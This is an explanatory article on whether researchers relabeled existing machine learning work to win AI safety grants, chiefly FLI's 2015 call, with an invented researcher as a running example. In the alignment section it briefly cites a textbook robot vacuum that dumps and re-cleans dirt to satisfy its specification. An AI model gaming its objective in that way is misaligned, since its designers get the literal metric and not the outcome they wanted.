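# Relabeling Existing Machine Learning Research to Fit AI Safety Funding Calls

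## What is relabeling, and how does it differ from a change of direction?

In research funding, relabeling means describing research as if it served a new funding purpose when the scientist would do the same work regardless. People tend to suspect it when a subject suddenly attracts money. After the US Congress earmarked $2.4 billion for nanotechnology, Eric Drexler, founder of the nanotechnology think tank the Foresight Institute, complained in *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) that work scientists had been doing for decades "is now being relabeled nanotechnology".

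AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, had its first formal funding call (a public request for research proposals on a stated subject) in 2015. Many potential applicants already worked on neighboring topics and could describe that work in new words. Nobody knows how many did so. Most of the direct evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that helped pay for the call. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the organization had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that address AI safety in name but continue what the researchers would have done anyway. The update raises this as a possibility. It gives no number and names no projects, and Open Philanthropy's staff had not evaluated the projects in depth. Daniel Dewey, whose impressions inform much of the update, had helped run the call, and staff of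 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which issued the call, reviewed the text before publication. These ties would, if anything, have made the writers more lenient, so the concern deserves some weight.

Marta, an invented example, is a computer scientist who proves properties of control software, the programs that read a machine's sensors and drive its motors. In her current project, she wants to prove that a warehouse robot will always stop before it touches a person, as long as its distance sensor is accurate to within five centimeters. She has two doctoral students, a half-finished proof tool and a grant that runs out next year. Then she reads a call for proposals on AI safety.

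She could change only the words, which is relabeling in its pure form. She would retitle "Compositional proofs for motion controllers" as "Provably safe autonomous agents" and add a paragraph about advanced AI to the introduction, but keep the same theorems, students and planned papers.

Marta could also keep the project and add a small safety part. Suppose one student spends one year out of three studying what happens to the proof when a neural network trained on examples replaces the hand-written controller. If Marta would not otherwise have set that problem, the student's year is a real change and the rest of the project is relabeled. Mixed proposals are probably the hardest to judge, because the safety part is genuine but a reviewer learns little from it about the rest of the budget.

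Or she could put the warehouse robot aside and take up a new problem. One that would suit her is how to verify systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) describe it in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which FLI published alongside its call. Her existing methods would not carry over unchanged. A program that rewrites itself would need assurance that its successor reasons correctly. But Gödel showed that no consistent formal system of sufficient power can prove its own consistency, and a similar obstacle blocks the obvious proof about a successor that reasons by the same rules. Marta would need new mathematics and perhaps new students. Such a move is reorientation, a real change in the problems a researcher works on, made in response to new funding or new arguments.

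The proposals might look much alike on paper. In *Governing Science*, a 2016 review of how policy and funding shape research, the sociologists Gläser and Laudel conclude that "window dressing" plays an important role in attempts to win grants, but that funders' priorities do shift what people study. They also describe researchers hiding a change of direction. Because selection panels favor proposals close to an applicant's earlier expertise, researchers "bootleg" money from existing grants to start something new. Marta might therefore propose familiar work and spend part of the money on self-modifying programs. The wording of a proposal is weak evidence of whether its author will change direction.

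### Additionality and relevance

Someone who complains about relabeling may mean that the grant changed nothing, or that the work is of no use to the funder. Additionality is the extent to which a grant causes work that would not otherwise have happened. Measuring it would require knowing what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. Relevance is the extent to which work helps with the problem the funder cares about, whether or not the grant caused it. It is hard to measure mostly because people have to wait to see whether the work helps, and have to agree on what the problem is. Both are matters of degree, but a two-by-two table is enough to show that work can have one without the other.

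| | Helps with the funder's problem | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Would not have happened without the grant** | Marta finds a way to verify programs that rewrite themselves, and AI developers adopt it. | Marta spends three years on self-modifying programs and proves a theorem about a toy model that no real system resembles. |
| **Would have happened anyway** | Marta finishes her planned proof tool, and engineers use it to check the emergency stop of an AI-controlled machine. | Marta finishes her planned proof about the warehouse robot, and it has no bearing on systems that learn. |

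Relabeled work can be useful. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest building AI systems on verified software such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification before FLI issued its call. A team that continued such work under a new title would be relabeling it, but might still give a safety funder something useful.

New work can also be useless. When Open Philanthropy explained its contribution to the 2015 call, it said the most significant risk was that the research might not contribute usefully to AI safety. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere, but did not consider this a major concern, partly because it hoped to build a community of researchers as well as get results. The table does not account for community building. A grant that doesn't change what Marta works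 on for the next three years could still bring her to a workshop where she picks up a different problem for the three years after.

If R is the value of a piece of work to the funder and p is the probability that it would have happened anyway, the grant's expected contribution is roughly (1 − p) × R. A relabeled project with R = 10 and p = 0.9 contributes 1, while a new project with R = 1 and p = 0.1 contributes 0.9. These numbers are made up. It also matters what Marta's previous funder does with the money it no longer spends on her, which the formula leaves out. If that money goes to another useful project, the safety grant has indirectly done some good.

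Low additionality is also different from relabeling. In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the 37 grants went to people or organizations in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar. It thought these grantees would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the call. Most of them presumably did not need to relabel their work, because its purpose was already safety. Open Philanthropy thought nine other projects were unlikely to have happened without the call and promising enough that it might have funded them itself, which would place them in the top left cell of the table. It had relatively low confidence in these judgments.

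### The research fields

Marta could relabel her work only because she already had a research field. The same is true of people who study robustness or fairness.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen to mislead it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of deliberately misleading inputs in machine learning (building programs that learn from data) to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception, repeated in many later papers, that the subject began in 2014, when other researchers fooled image-recognition networks with changes too slight for a person to notice. They list a 2007 workshop and the journal issue that followed it among the signs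 that the field was already established.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. The theorems, including Marta's, have a standard form: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions (the sensor is accurate), then the system's behavior satisfies certain requirements (the robot stops). Besides seL4, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite HACMS, a program of the US military research agency DARPA for building highly reliable software with formal methods. People who run critical machines have reason to want software that does not crash, whether or not it uses AI.

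Fairness research, the study of whether a system treats groups of people unequally and how to correct that, began decades before machine learning researchers took it up. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), the Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought American school and hiring tests under public scrutiny, and researchers responded with mathematical definitions of bias. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a test is fair if, among people who would succeed, the same proportion passes in every group. Machine learning researchers introduced an equivalent criterion in 2016. The earlier movement had largely disappeared by the end of the 1970s without agreeing on a definition, and Hutchinson and Mitchell date its machine learning successor from 2011.

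Alignment is the problem of making an AI system, including a very capable one, pursue what its designers or users intend. Proving that a system meets its specification does not solve this problem, because the specification may be wrong. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark take an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A proof that it meets its specification would be correct, but the specification should have concerned how clean the floor is. No theorem can certify that a specification captures what people want, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition. Three of the projects funded in 2015 tried to avoid this difficulty by having AI systems learn human preferences from watching human behavior.

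Alignment had a much smaller academic base than the other fields. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 call as the first grant opportunities explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Many of the academics best equipped to apply, with tools, students and publications already, probably came from older fields. Researchers still dispute whether work in those fields counts as safety research, regardless of its motive.

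### The funders

FLI is a research and outreach organization that, in Open Philanthropy's description, works to mitigate global catastrophic risks. It ran the 2015 call with money from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to his contribution. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, whose wealth "anchored" it, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent federal agency, is much larger. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2019) puts the agency's budget for that fiscal year at about $8.1 billion, and its share of all federally supported basic research at American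 colleges and universities at about 27 percent. Stuart Russell links the private and public funders, since he helped draft FLI's research priorities and also advocated for similar language in an NSF call.

### Why relabeling is usually not fraud

Marta's reworded proposal would probably not count as fraud even under the rules that govern federal money. *Detecting and Preventing Grant Fraud* (2020), by Maureen Weir, a special agent with the NSF Office of Inspector General, distinguishes fraud from error by intent. A person who commits fraud knowingly supplies false information, false statements or fraudulent documents. The office reports that a former professor who founded two companies was convicted after he asked NSF to pay for research that he knew had already been done in China, intending to spend the money on other company projects. Three other companies took money from several federal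 agencies for the same work, and NSF debarred them for five years. In each case, investigators could check a statement of fact and find it false. Marta does prove the theorems about controllers that she promises. She exaggerates their relevance to AI safety, but relevance is a matter of judgment and often arguable.

Research misconduct is a separate charge, and it also fits relabeling poorly. The federal definition, quoted in the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Research Misconduct*, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but not flattering descriptions of one's own work. A finding also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, and describing work in the way most likely to win funding is close to an accepted practice. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, note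 that researchers publish guides to "grantsmanship", the art of writing winning applications, and think it unlikely that integrity commissions would seriously investigate anyone for that alone. They still consider it dishonest and unfair to applicants who refrain from it.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how common such behavior is. Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members of the main research funder in Flanders and kept 704 responses. About 75 percent of those who answered the question admitted to overstating, at least sometimes, their confidence in the predictions in their proposals, and 28 percent did so regularly. The respondents were a convenience sample connected to one funder, and the survey gives no rate for relabeling old work, which is different from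 overstating confidence.

Marta could still mislead her funder. If she had already completed her proof and presented it as a plan, she would be making a false statement of the kind that helped convict the company founder. If she won the grant because of the small safety part and then quietly dropped it, she would at least owe her funder an explanation. NSF has a procedure for grantees to report or request changes to a project's objectives or scope. A private funder such as FLI sets its own terms, so the federal rules are only a guide to what it would tolerate. In practice, the boundary between honest and misleading proposals is less clear than the court cases suggest. According to interviews that Conix and colleagues cite, presenting ongoing or finished research as a plan is a popular strategy among applicants, and presumably most of them are never investigated.

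## Do researchers change direction when money is earmarked for a new subject?

Some researchers change direction when money is earmarked for a new subject, but they mostly move to subjects close to their existing work, and many return to their old subjects when the grant ends. Studies in medicine, physics and engineering have found roughly this pattern. There appears to be no comparable study of AI safety, so conclusions about that field have to be inferred from the others.

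### A model of the choice

Marta can relabel her project, switch to self-modifying programs or ignore the call. Rewriting the proposal might take her a week. Switching would take months of reading, and she would have to retrain her students, give up papers she would otherwise have published, and risk not being good at the new problem. She has to weigh all this against the size of the grant and the chance that reviewers notice the relabeling.

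Let G be what the grant is worth to a researcher, q the chance that reviewers fund a proposal they believe, and d the chance that they recognize a relabeled proposal and reject it. If she gives up r by relabeling her work and s by switching subjects, then relabeling is worth q(1 − d)G − r to her, and switching is worth qG − s. She does better by relabeling if s − r > dqG, meaning that the extra amount she would give up by switching is more than she expects to lose by being caught.

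The table uses invented numbers: a 20 percent chance of funding, $2,000 worth of Marta's time for rewriting and $30,000 worth for switching.

| Grant | Relabel, reviewers catch nobody | Relabel, they catch half | Relabel, they catch 90% | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| $200,000 | $38,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $198,000 | $98,000 | $18,000 | $170,000 |

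If reviewers never catch relabeled proposals, relabeling beats switching by $28,000 for Marta whatever the size of the grant, because both proposals have the same chance of winning the same money. The size of the grant starts to matter once she risks being caught. For a $200,000 grant, reviewers would have to catch more than 70 percent of relabeled proposals before she preferred to switch, but for a $1 million grant 14 percent would be enough. A $100,000 grant is too small to justify switching, so strict reviewers would only persuade her not to apply.

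The model may overstate the benefit of switching, because Marta's chance of winning might fall to 10 percent if she proposed a problem on which she had no record. She would then expect to lose $10,000 by switching for the $200,000 grant. But the model also overstates the expected cost of switching, because it includes the whole cost even if she loses the competition, when in practice she would pay most of it after winning.

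Scientists also differ in how hard they find it to change subject. One who is bored with controllers may welcome the change, and one who already works on self-modifying programs doesn't need to make it. A call can therefore fill up with suitable projects without anyone changing direction.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The best-known estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics comes from a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020). The NIH funds most of its research through open competitions but also issues requests for applications on topics it has chosen. The economist Kyle Myers used standard medical subject terms to measure how close each scientist's earlier papers were to each request, then looked at who applied. Because some requests offered more money than others, he could estimate how much extra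 funding would make up for a given distance.

Getting scientists to change direction took a lot of money. According to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, moving a scientist by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a move of that size "qualitatively small". In the abstract of the published version, he gives no figure and refers only to a substantial amount of funding, so the direction of the result is safer to rely on than the exact price. Similarity to past work mattered much more than money. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the paper's publisher, the American Economic Association, the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity is about 100 times that of being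 at the 80th.

Myers did not set out to study relabeling, but his results are relevant to it. Relabeling takes little effort, so if it had worked for scientists whose research was far from a topic, many of them should have applied whenever a lot of money was available. Mostly they did not. One likely reason is expert review. In his online appendix, Myers explains that NIH groups applications by scientific specialty for peer review, with bacterial pathogenesis as an example. Specialists of that kind would probably recognize an outsider's old project under a new title.

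AI safety in 2015 had few such specialists, so the chance of detection was probably lower. Most grants in the 2015 round were also far smaller than $1 million a year, so they would have been a weak reason to move. But Myers's price probably overstates what it would cost to move someone like Marta, because a theorist mainly has to learn new mathematics, while a medical laboratory may have to replace equipment, samples and trained staff. Many applicants would also have needed to change their research only slightly if the funder counted robustness or verification as safety, but much more if it wanted work on alignment.

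Myers adds that targeted calls may still be good value, because the scientists who pursue them appear to be more productive. That depends on having productive scientists near the topic. The results of *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggest that shifts away from familiar areas could lead to less impactful research, which is a reason for caution about drawing people in from further away. The paper also repeats an earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to support those already working on it. NIH can usually do this, but a funder of AI safety in 2015 could do it only on a small scale, since few academics worked on alignment.

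Scientists who cannot work without outside money are less free to keep their research subject. The sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities for *The art of getting funded*. Shrinking university budgets had made researchers more dependent on external grants, and the physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel concluded that adaptation affected the research itself, including its quality and innovativeness, so the physicists were changing more than their vocabulary.

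In a later handbook chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) sorted such responses into four kinds: changing the resource environment, acquiring resources, using them, and adapting the content of research. Reorientation is the last kind, while relabeling is probably best seen as a way of acquiring resources. Laudel generalizes from the physicists only to other resource-intensive fields. Marta needs salaries for her students but no laboratory, and could keep proving theorems without a grant, though more slowly. Researchers who train large neural networks are closer to the physicists' position.

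### Whether the change lasts

An application shows only what a scientist was willing to propose. Madsen and Nielsen (2024) examined what scientists did next in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, a study of 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched holders of thematic grants, whose aims the funder had proposed, with similar researchers who chose their own aims. They then used citations to track the topics of each person's papers before, during and after the grant. Holders of thematic grants changed their research more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

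Scientists give up less in a temporary move than is assumed in the model, because those who plan to return keep their old expertise. If AI safety grantees behaved the same way, a funder might get three years of work on a new problem without gaining a lasting researcher. This would not be relabeling, though it would be a poor result for a funder who hoped to build a community.

In Sweden, receiving the money seems to have made little difference to what researchers studied. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared scientists' publications with the texts of calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. In an earlier draft of the paper, the data covered 21 calls between 2011 and 2018 and included both successful and rejected applicants. Applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than comparable scientists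 who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners.

This has at least two possible explanations. Applying may give people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they lose, or the applicants may already have been turning toward the topic. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to know which is right. If the first explanation is right, the call had high additionality and the individual grants had little. AI safety might have gained in a similar way from academics whose 2015 proposals were rejected.

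Their method used a computer program to compare the words in papers with the words in calls, so a scientist who continued the same research but relabeled it in the funder's language could appear to have changed direction. Tests on published AI safety papers would have the same weakness.

The most recent comparison, by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), found even less change of direction. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* covers grant holders in Norway and Switzerland, and reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open ones. People's research changed gradually under both kinds of grant. It is not obvious why this differs from the British result, though RoRI points out that funders use "targeted" for very different programs.

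RoRI also found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the same researchers' wider output. The grant may have paid for a real side project while their other work continued, as in Marta's mixed proposal, or researchers may have credited the grant with whichever papers fitted it best. Either way, a funder who reads only the papers that acknowledge it will overestimate how much its grantees have changed. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, reported signs of a close match between targeted funding and what researchers published at an earlier stage of the project. The findings are compatible if much of the money went to people already working on the topic.

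The closest thing to a large-scale test of relabeling comes from European health research. The European Union wanted to fund less basic biology and more work on diagnosis, public health and health policy. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, trained a program to classify the descriptions of funded projects and the resulting publications into five levels of research, from basic biomedicine to health policy. In 2008–2014, the descriptions were spread fairly evenly over most of the levels. In 2015–2021, basic biomedicine made up less than 5 percent of the descriptions. Its share of the publications also fell, but by less, and it remained a substantial part of the output.

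Relabeling could explain some of that gap. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues describe grant proposals as strategic documents that researchers shape to fit a funder's priorities. But they also note that applied research depends on basic research, that publication incentives favor basic findings, and that a proposal is a different kind of text from a paper. They compared whole programs, so different people may have won the later grants. These data can't show how much of the gap is due to relabeling. A similar comparison in AI safety would include far fewer projects, so a handful of unusual ones could produce a similar gap by chance.

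### How far a label can stretch

Relabeling is easier when people disagree about what a label means. Nanotechnology is the standard example. Davis Baird, editor of the journal *Techné*, and a fellow editor recalled that some fifteen years earlier, people would have thought of making new nanometer-scale materials as synthetic chemistry or materials science. By the time they wrote, visions of a technological revolution and "huge governmental funding" had drawn almost all the natural and engineering sciences into nanotechnology.

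Stine Grodal, who studies how new fields form, describes the struggle that followed over the definition of nanotechnology. Core groups tried to narrow the definition and used it to challenge outsiders who wanted the field's resources. Groups that identified only weakly with the field pursued their own interests, whether or not its members still fit the definition. Eric Drexler's complaint about relabeling fits this pattern, since he had promoted the subject before the money arrived.

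Like nanotechnology, AI safety in 2015 had a small core and much larger neighboring fields, but it had far less money. Billions of dollars can draw in whole disciplines, while the few million available for AI safety could attract some individual researchers at most. "AI safety" is also a less precise label than "nano", which people stretched even though it refers to a measurable length.

The best figures on how often a label is wrong come from development aid. Since 1998 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has asked aid donors to mark projects that help limit greenhouse gases. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) checked these markers for 21 donor countries by searching project descriptions for keywords and classifying some by hand. Their database held 636,962 aid activities from 1995 to 2008, of which donors had marked 10,414 as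 relevant to climate change.

About 31 percent of the marked projects (3,226) clearly had nothing to do with climate change, even when the Michaelowas counted adaptation to a warmer climate, which the marker did not officially cover. One Belgian project concerned the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and another was a festival of love films. Only 27 percent were clearly about reducing or absorbing emissions. Another 2,867 had descriptions with too little detail to judge, and anyone classifying AI safety grants from short public summaries will probably have the same problem.

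Not all of this was embellishment. The Michaelowas also found 12,238 climate-related projects that donors had left unmarked, although about 9,000 of these were correctly unmarked under the official definition because they concerned adaptation. The United States marked virtually all its wildlife protection projects, which looks more like a misunderstanding than deliberate mislabeling. To separate error from politics, the Michaelowas tested whether marking varied with voters' environmental preferences, extreme weather and media coverage of climate policy, after controlling for project content. They concluded that political factors systematically influenced marking, alongside misreadings of the marker and careless coding. They acknowledge that their own coding may also contain mistakes, since they coded a huge number of projects quickly.

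The comparison with Marta is imperfect because here the donors were labeling their own spending, so it is more relevant to published totals of safety funding than to applicants. The case also shows how hard it can be to tell a new label from a real change. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that much of a more recent rise in aid marked for reducing emissions came from relabeling existing activity. But it acknowledges that donors may have adapted some of those projects to climate goals, which would be a partial change of direction.

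Climate aid projects are also easier to classify than AI safety research, because whether a project reduces emissions is at least a factual question, while people dispute what counts as AI safety.

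## What did the first AI safety call, in 2015, ask applicants to show?

FLI asked applicants to show that their research would make AI more robust or beneficial, and that it would do a lot of good per dollar. It also told them not to repackage existing work. But it defined the subject so broadly that much existing work qualified, and the budgets suited people who already had a research program.

FLI issued the call in January 2015, soon after Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million, and set aside about $6 million for the first round. Researchers could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, lasting up to three years. FLI also offered grants of up to about $1.5 million for new centers on AI policy.

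### The two criteria

The call, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), had two criteria, "topical" and "impactful". A project was topical if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. As a rule of thumb, any such project was eligible, even if FLI had not thought to list its subject. FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI robust and beneficial even if AI far exceeded its 2015 abilities. Applicants could meet this priority by studying advanced AI directly or by working on near-term problems whose solutions were "likely to be important first steps toward long-term solutions".

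FLI listed verification, validity, security and control as example topics in computer science. Validity meant making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't behave in unwanted ways. A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again fails on validity. Security meant preventing unauthorized people from manipulating a system, and control meant keeping meaningful human control over it once it is running. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. Topics in these other fields ranged from liability for self-driving cars to summer schools for graduate students.

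Reviewers would judge a project's impact by its expected benefit per dollar. Most of the factors FLI told them to consider were standard grant criteria, such as rigor, originality, feasibility in the time available and the team's qualifications for the topic. Some of these favor researchers who continue their existing work. Marta could cite her half-finished proof tool as evidence that she would complete it, but she would have no similar evidence to support a proposal to study self-modifying programs. Other factors, such as the chance of opening new lines of research, favor a change of direction. FLI was also willing to support high-risk work if the potential benefit was very high. It did not say how it would weight these factors, so applicants could not tell which would matter most.

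### How existing work could qualify

Marta's proof about the warehouse robot is verification, so it would pass the topical test almost unchanged. To get priority as well, she would have to argue that it is a first step toward making much more capable systems safe. She could find most of that argument in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss verification, validity, security and control as both short-term and long-term priorities. In the long-term part, they write that verified low-level software and hardware can eliminate large classes of bugs in general AI systems, and that such guarantees will become more valuable as systems become more powerful.

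They add that theoretical research could be particularly useful if researchers do it explicitly with very general and capable AI in mind. This might change which theorems Marta tries to prove, or it might change only the introduction to her paper.

FLI's longer list of topics, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, includes subjects that few existing programs covered, such as how to contain a very capable system or detect that it intends to deceive people. But FLI presented the list as incomplete and hoped applicants would propose "similarly relevant topics we didn't think of".

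There were good reasons for a broad call. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to predict confidently which research directions would matter once AI became advanced enough to pose significant risks. It hoped experts from varied backgrounds would try different approaches. A narrower call would have kept out more relabeled work, but probably also some useful ideas from neighboring fields.

### How FLI tried to screen it out

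FLI wanted its money "to complement, not supplement, conventional funding". It meant to support research that would otherwise go undone for lack of resources because it was long-term, non-commercial, speculative or outside the mainstream. This is close to asking for additionality. As a practical test, FLI wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from NSF, DARPA or corporate research departments, and vice versa, though it acknowledged that there would be overlaps.

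Marta's original project should fail this test, since DARPA was already funding similar work through HACMS. But the research priorities document cites HACMS as an example of progress. Its security section also describes another DARPA program, SAFE, which aimed to build hardware and software with fewer exploitable flaws. Citing these programs as background doesn't amount to asking for more of them, but someone who read both documents could reasonably have concluded that FLI wanted the kind of research DARPA funds.

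FLI probably did not devise the test with AI in mind, since almost the same sentence appears in the *FAQs* of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds speculative research in physics and cosmology. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who were both at FLI in 2015, had led the creation of FQxI about nine years earlier, as Aguirre explained in a guest post on the blog *Cosmic Variance*. FQxI gives a study of whether time travel is possible as an example of a suitable project. That topic alone suggests that a government agency is unlikely to fund the work. Government agencies already funded research on verification and computer security, so in those fields the test could work only if reviewers looked at the details of each project.

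The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) contains the clearest warning against relabeling. In one question, an imagined applicant wants to repackage a "usual, relatively mainstream AI research program". FLI replied that it was very sensitive to the problem of "fishing for money", meaning recasting an existing program so that it appears to fit the call. It would not fund such proposals, and it would not renew a grant if it funded one by mistake. FLI was worried about relabeling about two years before Open Philanthropy wrote that its own concern had grown. It is less clear when applicants saw the warning. The surviving page describes the first-round reviewers in the past tense, so FLI must have edited it after that round.

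To enforce the rule, reviewers needed to tell a repackaged research program from a new one. The table compares two applications Marta might have submitted, one relabeling her existing project and one switching to work on self-modifying programs.

| What FLI asked for | Stage | If Marta relabels | If Marta switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 300 to 500 words on why the project is topical and impactful | Initial proposal | Describes proofs about controllers as a step toward safe AI | Describes proofs about programs that rewrite themselves |
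| Full list of publications | Both | Many papers that use the same methods | The same papers, few of them on the new problem |
| Short statement of how the project fits her present research program | Full proposal | A close fit | A departure that she has to justify |
| List of present and pending financial support | Full proposal | A grant on controllers that ends next year | The same grant |

Marta's statement about her present research program is the most informative item, but a close fit suggests both that she is competent to do the work and that she might do it without the grant. FLI did not say which interpretation it preferred. Reviewers could learn from the list of financial support whether another funder was already paying for the same project, but not that Marta had planned to continue her research when her current grant ran out. FLI's required documents also did not include an account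 of what the applicant would do without the grant, although the aim of complementing conventional funding depends on this.

Applicants submitted the statement and the list of support only with the full proposal. In the first round, reviewers rejected about three quarters of the applications based on a short summary, a draft budget of at most 200 words and a CV. At this stage, applicants who had just begun to think about a new problem competed with people who could describe a mature project in the language of the call.

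The threat of losing a grant probably did little to deter relabeling. FLI reviewed multi-year grants annually, and its committee could reduce or end them. It checked whether the research was progressing and remained "consistent with the spirit of the original proposal". If Marta had relabeled her project, she would pass easily, because she would be proving the theorems she had promised. She would have more to explain if she switched to a more important safety problem halfway through.

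### Newcomers

FLI required applicants to list up to five representative papers and let them add five relevant ones if they had any. Applicants did not need to have published on the subject of their proposal. FLI said it wanted to encourage people to enter research areas where they might not have had opportunities before. Applicants did not need conventional academic credentials either, although reviewers would consider their qualifications.

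A scientist who changes direction usually has no papers on the new subject, so requiring safety publications would have excluded many of the people FLI hoped to attract. The money would have gone mostly to the few academics already working on AI safety. But the lack of this requirement also made relabeling easier, because reviewers could not treat a lack of safety papers as a warning sign when sincere newcomers had none either.

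Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell what types of research were eligible, which Open Philanthropy thought was somewhat to be expected with such a novel topic. The call probably contributed, since FLI accepted any project that made AI more robust but warned against projects that NSF might fund, and many robustness projects fit both descriptions. Applicants who are unsure what qualifies have a reason to copy the funder's vocabulary, whether or not their research is new. Some of the similarity between proposals and the call may therefore reflect caution more than an attempt to mislead.

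### The odds

FLI received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*) and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In July it chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy's contribution had raised the total above the original $6 million.

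About 12 percent of all applicants won a grant, as did roughly half of those who reached the second stage. FLI could grant only about 7 percent of the money requested. Applicants asked for about $330,000 on average, and the average grant was less than $200,000.

With so many applicants, FLI did not have to fund relabeled projects just to spend its budget. Open Philanthropy judged that funding all the high-quality proposals would take more money than was available, although it found significantly fewer very strong ones in the first round than FLI's poll of reviewers had implied. But a 12 percent chance of success made relabeling more attractive to applicants, who would lose little by it if FLI turned them down.

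### What the money could buy

The grants became smaller as the competition went on. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI took its first-round reviewers' advice and told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. That was below the range FLI had advertised. It had warned from the start that an inappropriately high budget could hurt a proposal's chances. Some applicants worried about the decision to shrink the average grant to fund more projects.

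The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists one center grant of $1.5 million and four conference and education grants totaling about $450,000. If the total was $7 million, the other 32 grants averaged about $158,000. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a first-round total of $6.5 million, which would make the average about $142,000.

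Many of the projects were to last three years. In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy put their average budget at around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. It was somewhat surprised by this and planned to find out why. The terms of Musk's donation may partly explain the low budgets. FLI had to spend his money evenly over three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects. Open Philanthropy helped restructure some one- and two-year projects to receive money over a longer period. Their annual budgets would have fallen unless the applicants also asked for more money.

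A budget of $60,000 a year is more useful for continuing a research program than for starting one. If Marta continues her work on controllers, she already has the students and most of the proof tool, and the grant can fill a gap in a salary or pay for her summer. To start on self-modifying programs, she might need a new student for several years, which the grant would not fully cover, so she would have to find a second funder. But FLI was looking for research that conventional funders would usually turn down, so the better her new project suited FLI, the harder it would be to find that funder. The easiest solution would be to attach the safety work to something another grant already supported.

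FLI also paid its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. Open Philanthropy concluded, partly from feedback from grantees, that this made it harder for grantees to plan their work and hiring. A professor who has to promise a doctoral student several years of support would find it easier to rely on such a grant if they had other money as a backup.

Small grants can still pay for new work where costs are low. AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what its effects might be, received $49,310 from FLI. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and $8,700 from another funder would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts did not have to change direction, because it already studied the future of AI. But FLI also allowed academics to use grants to buy time away from teaching, and a term without lectures might be enough for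 Marta to find out whether she can contribute to research on self-modifying programs. FQxI normally recommends paying for only 15 to 40 percent of a scientist's time, alongside their usual research. FLI's small grants may have encouraged similar side projects.

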